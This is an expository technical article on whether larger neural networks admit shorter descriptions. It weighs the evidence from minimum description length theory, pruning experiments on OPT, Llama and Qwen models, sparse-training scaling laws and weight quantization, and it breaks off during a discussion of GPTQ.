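# Whether the internal descriptions of larger neural networks become shorter: evidence from pruning, quantization and distillation

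## What it means for a larger network to have a shorter description

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. During training, the program makes predictions on batches of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. The usual measure of a network's size is N, its number of parameters, which ranges from tens of millions in small language models to hundreds of billions or more in large ones.

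Engineers compress trained networks to save storage and make them run faster. Their results also bear on an older question about intelligence. On one view, understanding something means having found a short description of it, and more capable minds have more systematic knowledge, in which most of the particulars follow from a few general principles. For example, a table of all the products of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but the procedure for long multiplication fits on a card and generates all of them.

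Applied to neural networks, the view leads to a prediction in three steps:

1. Capability rises with scale. Networks with more parameters and more training data do better.
2. Capable networks have systematic representations, and systematic representations are the ones with short descriptions.
3. So larger networks should have shorter descriptions.

Systematicity is linked to short descriptions almost by definition. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the link by defining a representation as compositional if it can express a great deal and can still be rebuilt from reusable parts by a simple function. The idea that capability brings systematicity is an empirical conjecture, which compression experiments can test.

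The conclusion depends on whether "shorter" means shorter in total or shorter for the same knowledge. A physicist can summarize mechanics in a few equations, while a first-year student may know it only as a collection of worked problems. But the physicist's knowledge as a whole surely takes longer to describe, because it includes quantum field theory, which the student hasn't learned.

### Loss, training tokens and the compute-optimal ratio

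The loss of a language model is its average penalty for wrong predictions. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 3 bits for a probability of 1/8 and zero for a probability of 1. Machine learning papers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

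Loss falls as N grows, and it falls as D, the number of training tokens, grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the results with a simple formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the loss that no model can get below, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. Three methods of estimating the best split all gave nearly equal growth in N and D, with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio is compute-optimal, meaning it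 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. Two later papers support this figure. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-analyzes the same data and gets different constants, but its range for the ratio is consistent with 20, with a point estimate of 25.6 when it keeps five outliers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gets about 20 under three different ways of counting the parameters.

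Twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for the cost of training. A company that expects heavy use of a model will often train a smaller network for far longer, because the smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. This is called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's widely used Llama 3 8B.

### Code length and the two-part code

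The code length of an object is the number of bits a sender must transmit so that a receiver can rebuild it. Codes and probabilities are nearly interchangeable. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the lengths ℓ(x) must satisfy Kraft's inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1, so short codewords are scarce, and using one leaves fewer for everything else. Conversely, any probability distribution Q defines a code that uses −log₂ Q(x) bits for x and is optimal to within one bit, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains. A language model's loss is the same expression, so its total loss over a text, in bits, is the length of the compressed text for a sender and receiver who both already have the model.

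Usually the receiver does not have it. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, put the problem as one of Alice sending labels for a set of images to Bob, who has the images but no trained network. Alice can send the network first and then the labels, compressed with its help. This is a two-part code, and its length is a sum:

$$L(x) = \min_{H}\,\big[\,L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)\,\big]$$

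The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model H with the smallest sum L(H) + L(x | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(x | H) is the number needed to describe the data x once the receiver has H. This preference is justified because short descriptions are scarce. At most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out, so a model with a short description that also fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit by luck.

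The length of a network's description depends on the code used to send it. Networks with billions of weights seem to conflict with the minimum description length (MDL) principle, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) traces that impression to a naive code that uses the same number of bits for every weight. A sender could instead drop weights that hardly matter, round the rest coarsely, or send a recipe for the training run in place of the trained weights, which is the idea behind prequential codes.

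### Four quantities, with an invented example

At least four different numbers go by the name of description length when people compare networks of different sizes:

- total compressed size, meaning all the bits needed for a trained network, under a stated method and a stated tolerated rise in loss;
- bits per parameter, which is that total divided by N;
- bits per training token, the same total divided by D;
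- code length at fixed loss, the bits needed to describe a network that reaches a given loss, compared across network sizes.

The total length of a network's description, its length per weight, and its total length at a fixed loss can change in different directions as networks grow. In an invented example, a small network has 1 billion weights and compresses to 6 bits per weight, or 6 gigabits in total. A large one has 10 billion weights and compresses to 4 bits per weight, or 40 gigabits. Both had compute-optimal training. A second copy of the large network, whose training stopped as soon as its loss matched the small one's, needs only 3 gigabits.

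All the compressed sizes are made up. The token counts and losses are a little better grounded, since they follow from the loss formula with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the re-analysis disputes some of those constants, so these figures give only a rough picture.

| | Small | Large | Large, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 200 billion | about 6 billion |
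| Loss (nats per token) | 2.53 | 2.11 | 2.53 |
| Total compressed size | 6 gigabits | 40 gigabits | 3 gigabits |
| Bits per parameter | 6 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Bits per training token | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The fully trained large network has a third fewer bits per parameter than the small network, but its total description is almost seven times as long. The prediction therefore appears confirmed when judged by bits per parameter and refuted when judged by total file size. The copy of the large network that stopped training early has a total description half as long as the small network's, but it has more bits per training token because it reached the same loss on less than a third of the text.

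(A length of 0.3 bits per weight may look impossible. It isn't, because a code can spend next to nothing on weights that the receiver can regenerate or set to zero.)

The prediction is most plausible as a claim about code length at fixed loss. The large network takes 40 gigabits to describe partly because it contains more knowledge, and that length doesn't count against its being systematic. Comparing networks at the same loss removes most of the difference in knowledge, but not all of it, since two networks can reach the same average loss while being good at different parts of the text. The drawback is that this comparison uses a network nobody would want to deploy. By the 6ND rule, the copy of the large network that stopped training early used three times as much computation as the small network to reach the same loss.

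Total compressed size, by contrast, probably has to rise. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study the shortest two-part code available to someone with limited computing time, and they call the model's share of it epiplexity. They assume that larger networks learn more from each example and that scaling model size or data alone has diminishing returns. Under those assumptions, the model's share typically grows with the computing budget, while the part of the data that remains unpredictable shrinks, though they also give a counterexample. If they are roughly right, the prediction that larger networks have shorter descriptions should fail for total size.

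MDL doesn't support the total-size reading either. In the example, the fully trained large network takes 34 gigabits more to send than the small one, but it saves about 0.6 bits on every token of text sent afterwards. The large network therefore gives the shorter total code only when there are more than about 55 billion tokens to send (ignoring the small losses from compression).

Bits per training token also matter for generalization. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, prove a bound on how much worse a language model can do on fresh text than on its training text. The bound depends mainly on the model's code length divided by the number of training tokens, D. At b bits per weight, this ratio is b × N/D, or about b/20 on the compute-optimal path, where N/D stays near 1/20. They argue that the ratio falls with scale because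 the information in the weights grows more slowly than the data. That would favor better generalization, but the total code length could still grow.

### Compressible is not the same as compact

Papers on compression often report the factor by which a network shrank. This ratio measures how wasteful the original file was. Suppose both fully trained networks in the example were stored at 16 bits per weight. The small one then shrinks from 16 gigabits to 6, a factor of 2.7, and the large one from 160 to 40, a factor of 4. The large network is more compressible, but its description is still almost seven times as long. If the same networks had been stored at 32 bits per weight, both factors would double, even though what the networks had learned would be the same.

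Blier and Ollivier collected published results on two standard sets of labelled images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), and asked how many bits Alice would need to send Bob the labels. Without a model, using a code that treats the ten classes as equally likely, she needs 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 kilobits for CIFAR10. Networks stored at 32 bits per weight take up at least 8.6 megabits for MNIST and 428 megabits for CIFAR10. Compression methods reduced these to about 400 kilobits and 14 megabits, factors of more than 20 and about 30, with no loss of accuracy. But the compressed networks alone were still about twice as long as the plain list of labels on MNIST and over 80 times as long on CIFAR10, so a two-part code that sends the network and then the labels would be longer than sending the labels without a model.

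A high shrinkage ratio in a large network is weak evidence of systematic knowledge. The network may have learned general rules and left much of its capacity unused, or its designers may only have given it more weights than it needed. The relevant measure is the network's size after compression, compared with that of another network that does the same job.

### Why every measured length is an upper bound

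The ideal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, so the choice of language hardly matters for large objects. No computable method can produce descriptions shorter than K(x) by more than a constant.

Nobody can compute K, and lower bounds on it are harder to prove than upper bounds. A million-bit program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most a million bits, but proving that K(x) is at least a million bits would require ruling out every shorter program, including those that run for ages before printing anything. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that for any given formal system there is a constant above which no lower bound on a particular string's complexity can be proved in that system, even though nearly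 all strings are close to maximally complex. Finzi and colleagues note in the epiplexity paper that this constant is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines, whereas frontier models have encoded terabytes.

Pruning, rounding and every other compression method can give only an upper bound on the length of a network's shortest description, and a better method may find a much shorter one. An untrained network is the clearest example of how far off the bound can be. Its 10 billion random weights, at 16 bits each, fill 160 gigabits, and an ordinary file compressor will find almost nothing to remove. But a pseudorandom number generator produced the weights, so a few lines of code and the seed are enough to describe them all exactly.

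The untrained network also shows why description length is only meaningful alongside a measure of performance. Its description is shorter than that of any trained network. Training adds information to the weights, and the prediction is about how compactly a network stores that information.

Upper bounds also make trends hard to interpret. If the best known method needs 6 gigabits to describe one network and 3 to describe a larger one with the same loss, the larger network certainly has a description of 3 gigabits or less, but the smaller network may have one that short too. The trend may arise only because the method works better on large networks. Chaitin's theorem means we can't rule this out by proof, but it becomes less likely if several methods that work in unrelated ways give the same trend.

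### Size as a stand-in for capability

The prediction is about capability, but most experiments vary size, and a more capable network can be smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks, and at equal bits per weight its description would be one quarter as long. Greater systematicity need not be the reason for this match with the prediction, because Gopher was trained on barely one token per parameter, too little data to make full use of its weights.

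Smaller networks can also catch up by overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports experiments in which very small models, given enough data, matched larger compute-optimal ones in loss and on practical tasks.

This is a practical problem for anyone who downloads public models and plots compressibility against size. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) checked the reports of 257 base models, meaning models before any later fine-tuning. Among dense models, which use all their weights on every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Even if every model compressed to exactly 4 bits per weight, bits per training token would rise about thirtyfold from the smallest group to the largest,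 purely because companies chose to train the small models on far more data for their size.

One remedy is to compare models of different sizes at the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. For their 2025 bound, Finzi and colleagues used Pythia, an open family of language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with many intermediate versions saved during training. From each size they took a version that had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. The loss still falls from each size to the next, so this kind of comparison provides evidence about bits per parameter and total description size, but not about code length at fixed loss.

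## Pruning: how many weights can be removed as models grow

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, and the share of zeros is called the network's sparsity. A network that works as well with half its weights set to zero can be described in fewer bits than its original file uses.

The claim that larger networks can lose a larger share of their weights goes back at least to *Train Large, Then Compress* by Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020). They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with 3 to 24 layers and several widths. Each version trained for a million seconds, so the larger ones took fewer steps. They then trained each network further on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Finally, they deleted the smallest weights 15% at a time, retraining between rounds to recover the lost accuracy.

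The larger networks could lose more weights before their accuracy fell. For most numbers of nonzero weights, the most accurate network was a large one that had been heavily pruned. Li and colleagues concluded that, for certain accuracies, larger networks contain smaller subnetworks that reach the same accuracy. This is close to the prediction about code length at fixed loss. But the study counted only the surviving weights, not the bits needed to record their positions. It also measured accuracy on narrow tasks, for which a network can discard most of what it learned about language.

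To look for a cause, they rounded the weights of 6-, 12- and 24-layer networks to 4 bits or pruned them to 60% sparsity, and measured how far the weights moved. The errors from both rounding and pruning were smaller and less variable in the deeper networks. They did not explain why the weights of deeper networks are easier to approximate, and left this as an open question.

### SparseGPT and the OPT family

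Retraining between rounds of pruning takes too much computation for networks with many billions of weights. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found a way to prune such networks in one pass without retraining. They tested it mainly on OPT, a family of open language models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

Their method works on one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W. SparseGPT looks for a sparse matrix that gives nearly the same outputs on a sample of ordinary web text (128 passages of 2,048 tokens):

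$$\min_{M,\widehat W}\ \lVert WX-(M\odot \widehat W)X\rVert_2^2$$

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks which weights survive, and Ŵ holds the adjusted values of the survivors. Finding the best mask and the best values together is NP-hard, but once the mask is fixed, the values are the solution to an ordinary least-squares problem. Suppose the method deletes a single weight w_m from a row. The best adjustment δ to the rest of the row, and the error ε that remains afterwards, are

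$$\delta=-\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},\qquad H=XX^{\top}$$

The matrix H records how the inputs vary together. If two inputs are almost always equal, the method can delete the weight on one and add its value to the weight on the other, and the output hardly changes. So even a large weight can be removed with little effect on the output when other inputs duplicate its input, while removing a small weight can change the output substantially if its input is strong and unlike the rest.

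Doing this exactly would require a separate matrix inversion for every row. SparseGPT instead moves through the columns from left to right and adjusts only the weights to the right of each deleted one, so all rows can share the same inverses. On OPT-2.7B, the error with this shortcut was about 20% larger than with the exact solution. Frantar and Alistarh used the shortcut to prune the 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on a single GPU.

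The table gives their results at 50% sparsity on two text datasets, WikiText-2 and C4. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The last column converts the change in C4 perplexity back into a change in loss.

| Parameters | WikiText-2 perplexity, before → after | C4 perplexity, before → after | Rise in loss on C4 (nats) |
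|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 → 36.85 | 26.56 → 33.42 | 0.23 |
| 350 million | 22.00 → 31.58 | 22.59 → 29.18 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 → 17.46 | 16.07 → 19.36 | 0.19 |
| 2.7 billion | 12.47 → 13.48 | 14.32 → 15.78 | 0.10 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 → 11.55 | 12.71 → 13.73 | 0.08 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 → 11.17 | 12.06 → 12.97 | 0.07 |
| 30 billion | 9.56 → 9.79 | 11.45 → 11.97 | 0.04 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 → 9.32 | 10.99 → 11.41 | 0.04 |
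| 175 billion | 8.35 → 8.21 | 10.13 → 10.36 | 0.02 |

The damage on C4 shrinks about tenfold from the smallest network to the largest. The two largest networks improve slightly on WikiText-2 but not on C4 or a third dataset, and Frantar and Alistarh treat the improvement as a quirk of the WikiText-2 text. They suggest that larger models are easier to prune because they have more parameters than they need, but they call this speculation.

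The trend disappears with magnitude pruning, a cruder method that deletes the smallest weights and leaves the others unchanged. At 50% sparsity, it raises WikiText-2 perplexity to 193 for the 125-million-parameter model and to about 43,000 for the 175-billion-parameter model. On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning preserves accuracy only up to about 10% sparsity, and accuracy collapses beyond 30%, whereas SparseGPT reaches 60% with a comparable loss of accuracy. One would conclude from magnitude pruning alone that larger networks are harder to compress.

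How many weights a model can lose depends partly on the pruning method, and methods are still improving. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, changed SparseGPT's objective to preserve the differences between a layer's outputs for different inputs. This beat the original at every sparsity from 50% to 75% on Llama 2, another Meta family, and the gains grew with sparsity. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, achieved a much larger gain by removing weights in 32 stages and training a small fraction of the remaining weights after each one. At 90% sparsity, Llama 2 7B has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 1,369 with SparseGPT and 21 with the gradual method.

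### What the mask costs

Sparsity isn't yet a code length. A receiver who gets a list of surviving weights also needs to know where they go. At sparsity s, with b bits for each survivor, the cost per original weight is

$$(1-s)\,b + H(s),\qquad H(s)=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

where H(s) is the cost of an efficiently coded mask whose zeros follow no pattern. At 50% sparsity the mask costs a full bit per weight. Halving the number of 16-bit weights therefore brings the cost down to 9 bits per weight, not 8. With 4-bit survivors the cost is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits, so the mask makes up a third of the description.

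Frantar and Alistarh tried this combination on OPT-175B and got a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.29. The original model has 8.35, and a version with all weights rounded to 3 bits has 8.68. At 3 bits each, 175 billion weights take up about 66 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes at 16 bits.

That is a large saving, but the compressed model is still far larger than the smaller OPT models at the same 3 bits per weight. OPT-66B takes about 25 gigabytes and OPT-13B about 5. Shrinking OPT-175B to 25 gigabytes, with the remaining weights stored at 4 bits each, would require removing about 86% of its weights, well past the 60% at which SparseGPT preserves most of the model's accuracy. Total compressed size rises with N here, as expected from the epiplexity argument in the previous section.

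Code length at fixed loss is the more interesting measure, and the OPT table allows a rough test of it. OPT-66B with half its weights removed has a C4 perplexity of 11.41, close to the intact OPT-30B's 11.45. The pruned OPT-30B (11.97) is similarly close to the intact OPT-13B (12.06), while the pruned OPT-13B (12.97) is slightly worse than the intact OPT-6.7B (12.71). Removing half the weights therefore gives roughly the performance of an ordinary model half the size, but the pruned model also needs a mask recording which weights remain. With 16-bit weights, the pruned OPT-66B takes 74 gigabytes including the mask, while the intact OPT-30B takes 60 for practically the same loss.

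Heavier pruning makes the comparison worse for large networks. Randrianantenaina and colleagues report results for three sizes of Llama 2 that happen to end at almost the same loss on C4. The bit counts below come from applying the formula above to the networks' nominal sizes, with 16 bits for each remaining weight.

| Network | Sparsity | C4 perplexity | Bits per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
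| Llama 2 7B | 70% | 10.87 | 5.7 | 5 gigabytes |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 11.10 | 3.9 | 6 gigabytes |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 11.00 | 2.1 | 18 gigabytes |

Bits per weight fall by almost two thirds from the smallest network to the largest, but the total size more than triples. The intact Llama 2 7B, at 14 gigabytes, is smaller than the pruned 70B and performs much better, with a perplexity of 7.26. The 70B's total may be the loosest of these upper bounds, because the method used the same amount of text to repair each network, which meant less text per weight for the 70B. Still, the pruned 70B's description would have to be less than a third as long to match the pruned 7B's.

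Deleting whole units instead of scattered weights means the mask takes almost no space to store, but the results still don't support the prediction. *Olica* (2025) notes that in several earlier studies the first-generation LLaMA-13B, with half its structure removed, did notably worse than the intact LLaMA-7B, even after retraining.

These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that larger models had smaller subnetworks at a given accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain this. Their networks had to keep only what helps to judge pairs of sentences and were trained further on that task during pruning, whereas the language models here had to go on predicting general text.

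### Were the largest OPT models undertrained?

Even the trend in damage per weight may have a less interesting cause than size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe a single training schedule for the family, 300 billion tokens long, on a corpus of about 180 billion tokens. If every model completed the schedule, the smallest saw 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest saw 1.7. The compute-optimal ratio of about 20 falls near OPT-13B, and the three larger models, which SparseGPT prunes with the least damage, may, like Gopher, have had too little data to make full use of their weights. (Peak learning rates also differed, from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest.)

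Some independent evidence supports this explanation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that changing a network's weights by a given amount damages its abilities more the longer it was trained. But Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in 2020 and found no sign of it. They took RoBERTa models from different points in training, adapted them to MNLI and rounded their weights to 4 bits. The loss of accuracy depended on the size of the model and hardly at all on how long it had trained. However, they tested only rounding, not pruning, and their training corpus of 3.4 billion words was tiny by later standards.

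Newer families are a better test because they were trained on far more data. In *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pruned three of them to 50% sparsity without retraining. Their method ranks weights by size and by the strength and variability of their inputs, then rescales the remaining weights to restore the strength of the layer's signals. Qwen2.5 is a family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

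| Network | WikiText-2 perplexity, before → after | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 → 6.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 → 5.32 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 → 3.81 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 → 8.17 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 → 5.18 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.85 → 7.67 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.29 → 6.78 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.02 → 5.91 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.88 → 4.79 | 0.21 |

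Results no longer improve steadily with size. Measured in nats, the largest network in all three families loses at least as much as the smallest, and in Llama 3 it loses twice as much. Llama 2 70B's perplexity rises by fewer points than the 7B's (0.69 against 1.07), but only because it started lower. In nats, the two lose about the same.

Undertraining can't explain the Llama 3 result. If the 70B model was trained on the same text as the 8B, it had only about 220 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1,900 for the 8B, so undertraining should have made it the easier of the two to prune. Llama 3 70B may be an unusual network. Applying Yu and colleagues' rescaling step after Wanda, an older method, raised its perplexity from 5.80 to 6.83, but helped or made no difference in every other network in the table.

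The pruning method also affects the direction of the trend. Under Wanda alone, the two larger Qwen2.5 models lose clearly less than the two smaller ones. At 90% sparsity, an earlier training-based method named ELSA leaves Llama 2 13B with a higher WikiText-2 perplexity than the 7B (30.2 against 28.0), while the gradual method of Randrianantenaina and colleagues leaves it with a lower one (17.5 against 21.0). So the OPT trend holds for OPT under SparseGPT but isn't a general law of large networks. Undertraining could plausibly explain much of the trend, though nobody has yet shown this by pruning a family of models of different sizes trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

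### Removing whole layers and other large parts

Larger networks seem to tolerate the removal of entire layers better, at least in one recent family. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. With 12.5% of layers removed, perplexity rises by a factor of 1.96 in the 4B model, 1.70 in the 12B and 1.61 in the 27B, equivalent to increases in loss of 0.67, 0.53 and 0.48 nats. At half that ratio, the damage doesn't fall steadily with size, and the 12B model degrades most.

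Removing an eighth of Gemma 3 27B's layers raises its perplexity from 7.45 to about 12, which is worse than the intact 4B model's 10.21. The mask that records which layers were removed needs only about one bit per layer, but removing a whole layer discards useful weights along with useless ones.

Pruning works better when the parts removed are smaller. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an adjustable gate on each attention head and each channel (one hidden unit and its connections) while keeping all the original weights frozen. When they removed 20% of the structure of Qwen3-32B, performance on standard tasks fell by about 1%. Averages like that can hide uneven damage. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that a newer Qwen model with 30% pruning keeps 97.5% of its original coverage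 of an easy set of programming problems but only 67.6% of its coverage of a hard one.

### Sparsity built in from the start

All these experiments start from a finished dense network, and a poor result may reflect the difficulty of finding good zeros afterwards. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, avoid this problem by training networks that are sparse throughout. At every step they keep only the largest weights for the network's computation. They fitted the results with a variant of the usual loss formula:

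$$L=\frac{a}{(N\cdot \mathrm{eff})^{b}}+\frac{c}{D^{d}}+e$$

Multiplying a sparse network's total number of weights, including zeros, by "eff" gives the size of a dense network that performs equally well. At 50% sparsity, eff is 0.871, so a network with a billion weights, half of them zero, performs like a dense network with 871 million weights. At 75% sparsity, eff is 0.622.

Sparse training shortens the description at fixed loss. With 16-bit weights and the mask included, a 50% sparse network takes 9 / 0.871, or 10.3 bits per equivalent dense weight, about 35% less than the dense network's 16. At 75% sparsity the saving is about 52%. This modestly supports the prediction, since a network with more positions but fewer nonzero weights can reach the same loss with fewer bits. The saving would shrink if the remaining weights took only 4 bits each, because the mask would still take as many bits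 as before.

But eff doesn't depend on N, so sparsity saves the same percentage in small and large networks and doesn't support the claim that descriptions shorten as networks grow. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) describes an earlier formula for sparse training that also keeps the effect of sparsity separate from the exponent on N. Frantar and colleagues trained their models near the compute-optimal ratio and checked that doubling the data left the multipliers nearly unchanged for two compression settings. Their results are the best-controlled evidence on pruning and size so far, and they show no trend. However, their models were smaller than the largest OPT models, and the formula they set out to fit already had a constant multiplier.

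### Compressibility from width alone

Even if the OPT trend had held everywhere, it would be unclear whether it had anything to do with what the networks learned, because two recent sets of theorems derive compressibility from the shape of a network.

El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, study networks made of weight matrices, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. They prove that for any chosen share of weights and any error tolerance, a network with wide enough layers of the right shape has a pruned version that keeps roughly that share and stays within the tolerance.

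The main idea is to prune at random without bias. With probability p, the procedure replaces a weight w by w/p, and otherwise it replaces w by zero. The average value is still w, so the first-order effect on the loss cancels, and what remains depends on the variance, w²(1−p)/p. Take a layer with n inputs and k outputs, with no weight larger than c/√n and an input vector of length at most 1. If every weight goes through this lottery independently, the expected squared error over all the outputs is at most

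$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot c^2\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which shrinks as the number of inputs grows relative to the number of outputs. Since the average over all lotteries is small, at least one particular set of zeros must do that well. (The actual proof handles the weights one at a time and always picks the one whose replacement disturbs the loss least.)

The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It holds for any distribution of bounded inputs, and its condition on the size of the weights comes from a standard method for random initialization, so an untrained network can also satisfy it. The theorem is about the share of weights that remain after pruning, so it supports a fall in bits per parameter but not in total bits.

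The proof's conditions are also far from those found in practice. El Cheairi and colleagues measured the relevant constants in TinyBERT, a small language model. With those values and half the weights kept, their condition for wide layers limits the ratio of outputs to inputs to about 0.0004 times a further constant that depends on the tolerated error. Unless that constant is very large, a layer would need thousands of inputs for each output. However, their simulations show pruning error falling with width in ordinary small networks, so the mechanism probably operates well outside the range the proof covers.

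Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, reach a stronger conclusion from symmetry. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its d hidden units, so reordering the units changes nothing. If each unit is a point in a bounded space of m dimensions, then a large number of units must crowd together. One can replace a crowded cluster with a few of its own members, weighted so that the cluster's averages, pairwise products and higher moments up to order k stay the same. The number of members needed is at most the binomial coefficient

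$$\binom{m+k}{k}$$

which is 21 for two-dimensional units and moments up to order 5. For smooth functions the remaining error is tiny when the cluster is small. Repeating the step shrinks the width from d to the order of (log d)^m, with an error that vanishes as d grows.

This compression also works on untrained networks. Standard training rules treat all hidden units alike, so the final network is also a symmetric function of the starting weights. Wang and colleagues show that if a network is compressed before training and its gradients are suitably rescaled, it ends up making nearly the same predictions as the full one. In an experiment on learning a function of two variables, they cut a network from 10,000 hidden units to 1,000 before training, and its loss stayed almost identical to the original's throughout. This redundancy exists before training, so it can't be a sign of systematic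 knowledge.

The theorem keeps m fixed while d grows. This is its main weakness for language models, where a hidden unit has thousands of incoming weights. With m = 4,096, even matching the moments only up to order 2 can take 8.4 million units, far more than a layer contains. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that language data has an effective dimension of about 10, which might make the theory more relevant. They leave the compression rate for deep networks as an open question.

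Neither theorem comes close to explaining the OPT figures in detail, but together they make it risky to infer anything about a wide network's knowledge from its many removable weights. A more telling experiment would fix the width and vary what the network learns, for instance by training one copy on real labels and another on shuffled ones. If systematic knowledge makes weights removable, the copy trained on real labels should tolerate heavier pruning, even though both have the same width and symmetry.

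## Quantization: how many bits each weight needs

Quantization keeps every weight but stores each one more coarsely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, whereas pruning either keeps a weight at full precision or sets it to zero. Quantization needs no mask, so each parameter takes only the chosen number of bits plus a small overhead. If larger networks hold their knowledge in a more systematic form, one might expect them to work with coarser weights.

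### Rounding to a grid, and the cost of outliers

The simplest method replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With b bits there are 2^b grid points, and the largest weight in the group sets the spacing s:

$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1},\qquad \hat w=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

The receiver needs the whole numbers round(w/s) and one copy of the spacing s. Each extra bit per weight roughly halves s and the typical error.

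An outlier is a value much larger than its neighbors, and it makes the quantization grid coarser for all of them. Suppose the weights in a row lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so that a 4-bit grid has a spacing of about 0.014. If one weight in the row is 1.0 instead, the spacing grows to 0.14, and every weight smaller than 0.07 in magnitude becomes zero. Restoring the old spacing would take more than three extra bits for every weight in the row.

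The usual remedy is to divide the weights into small groups, each with its own spacing. *QATFactory* (2026) describes two common 4-bit formats that do this. In MXFP4, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. In NVFP4, only 16 weights share a scale, which raises the average to 4.5 bits.

Outliers cause even more trouble in the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. But activations add nothing to a network's description, because the receiver can compute them from the weights. Experiments that round only the weights are therefore the most relevant here.

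### How GPTQ compensates for rounding errors

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, developed the layer-by-layer approach that SparseGPT later applied to pruning. After rounding a weight w_q, GPTQ adjusts the weights in the same row that it has not yet rounded:

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q-\mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}_{:,q}$$

Here quant(w_q) is the rounded value, and H again records how the inputs vary together. The adjustment works as it does in SparseGPT, and pruning is the special case in which quant(w_q) is zero.

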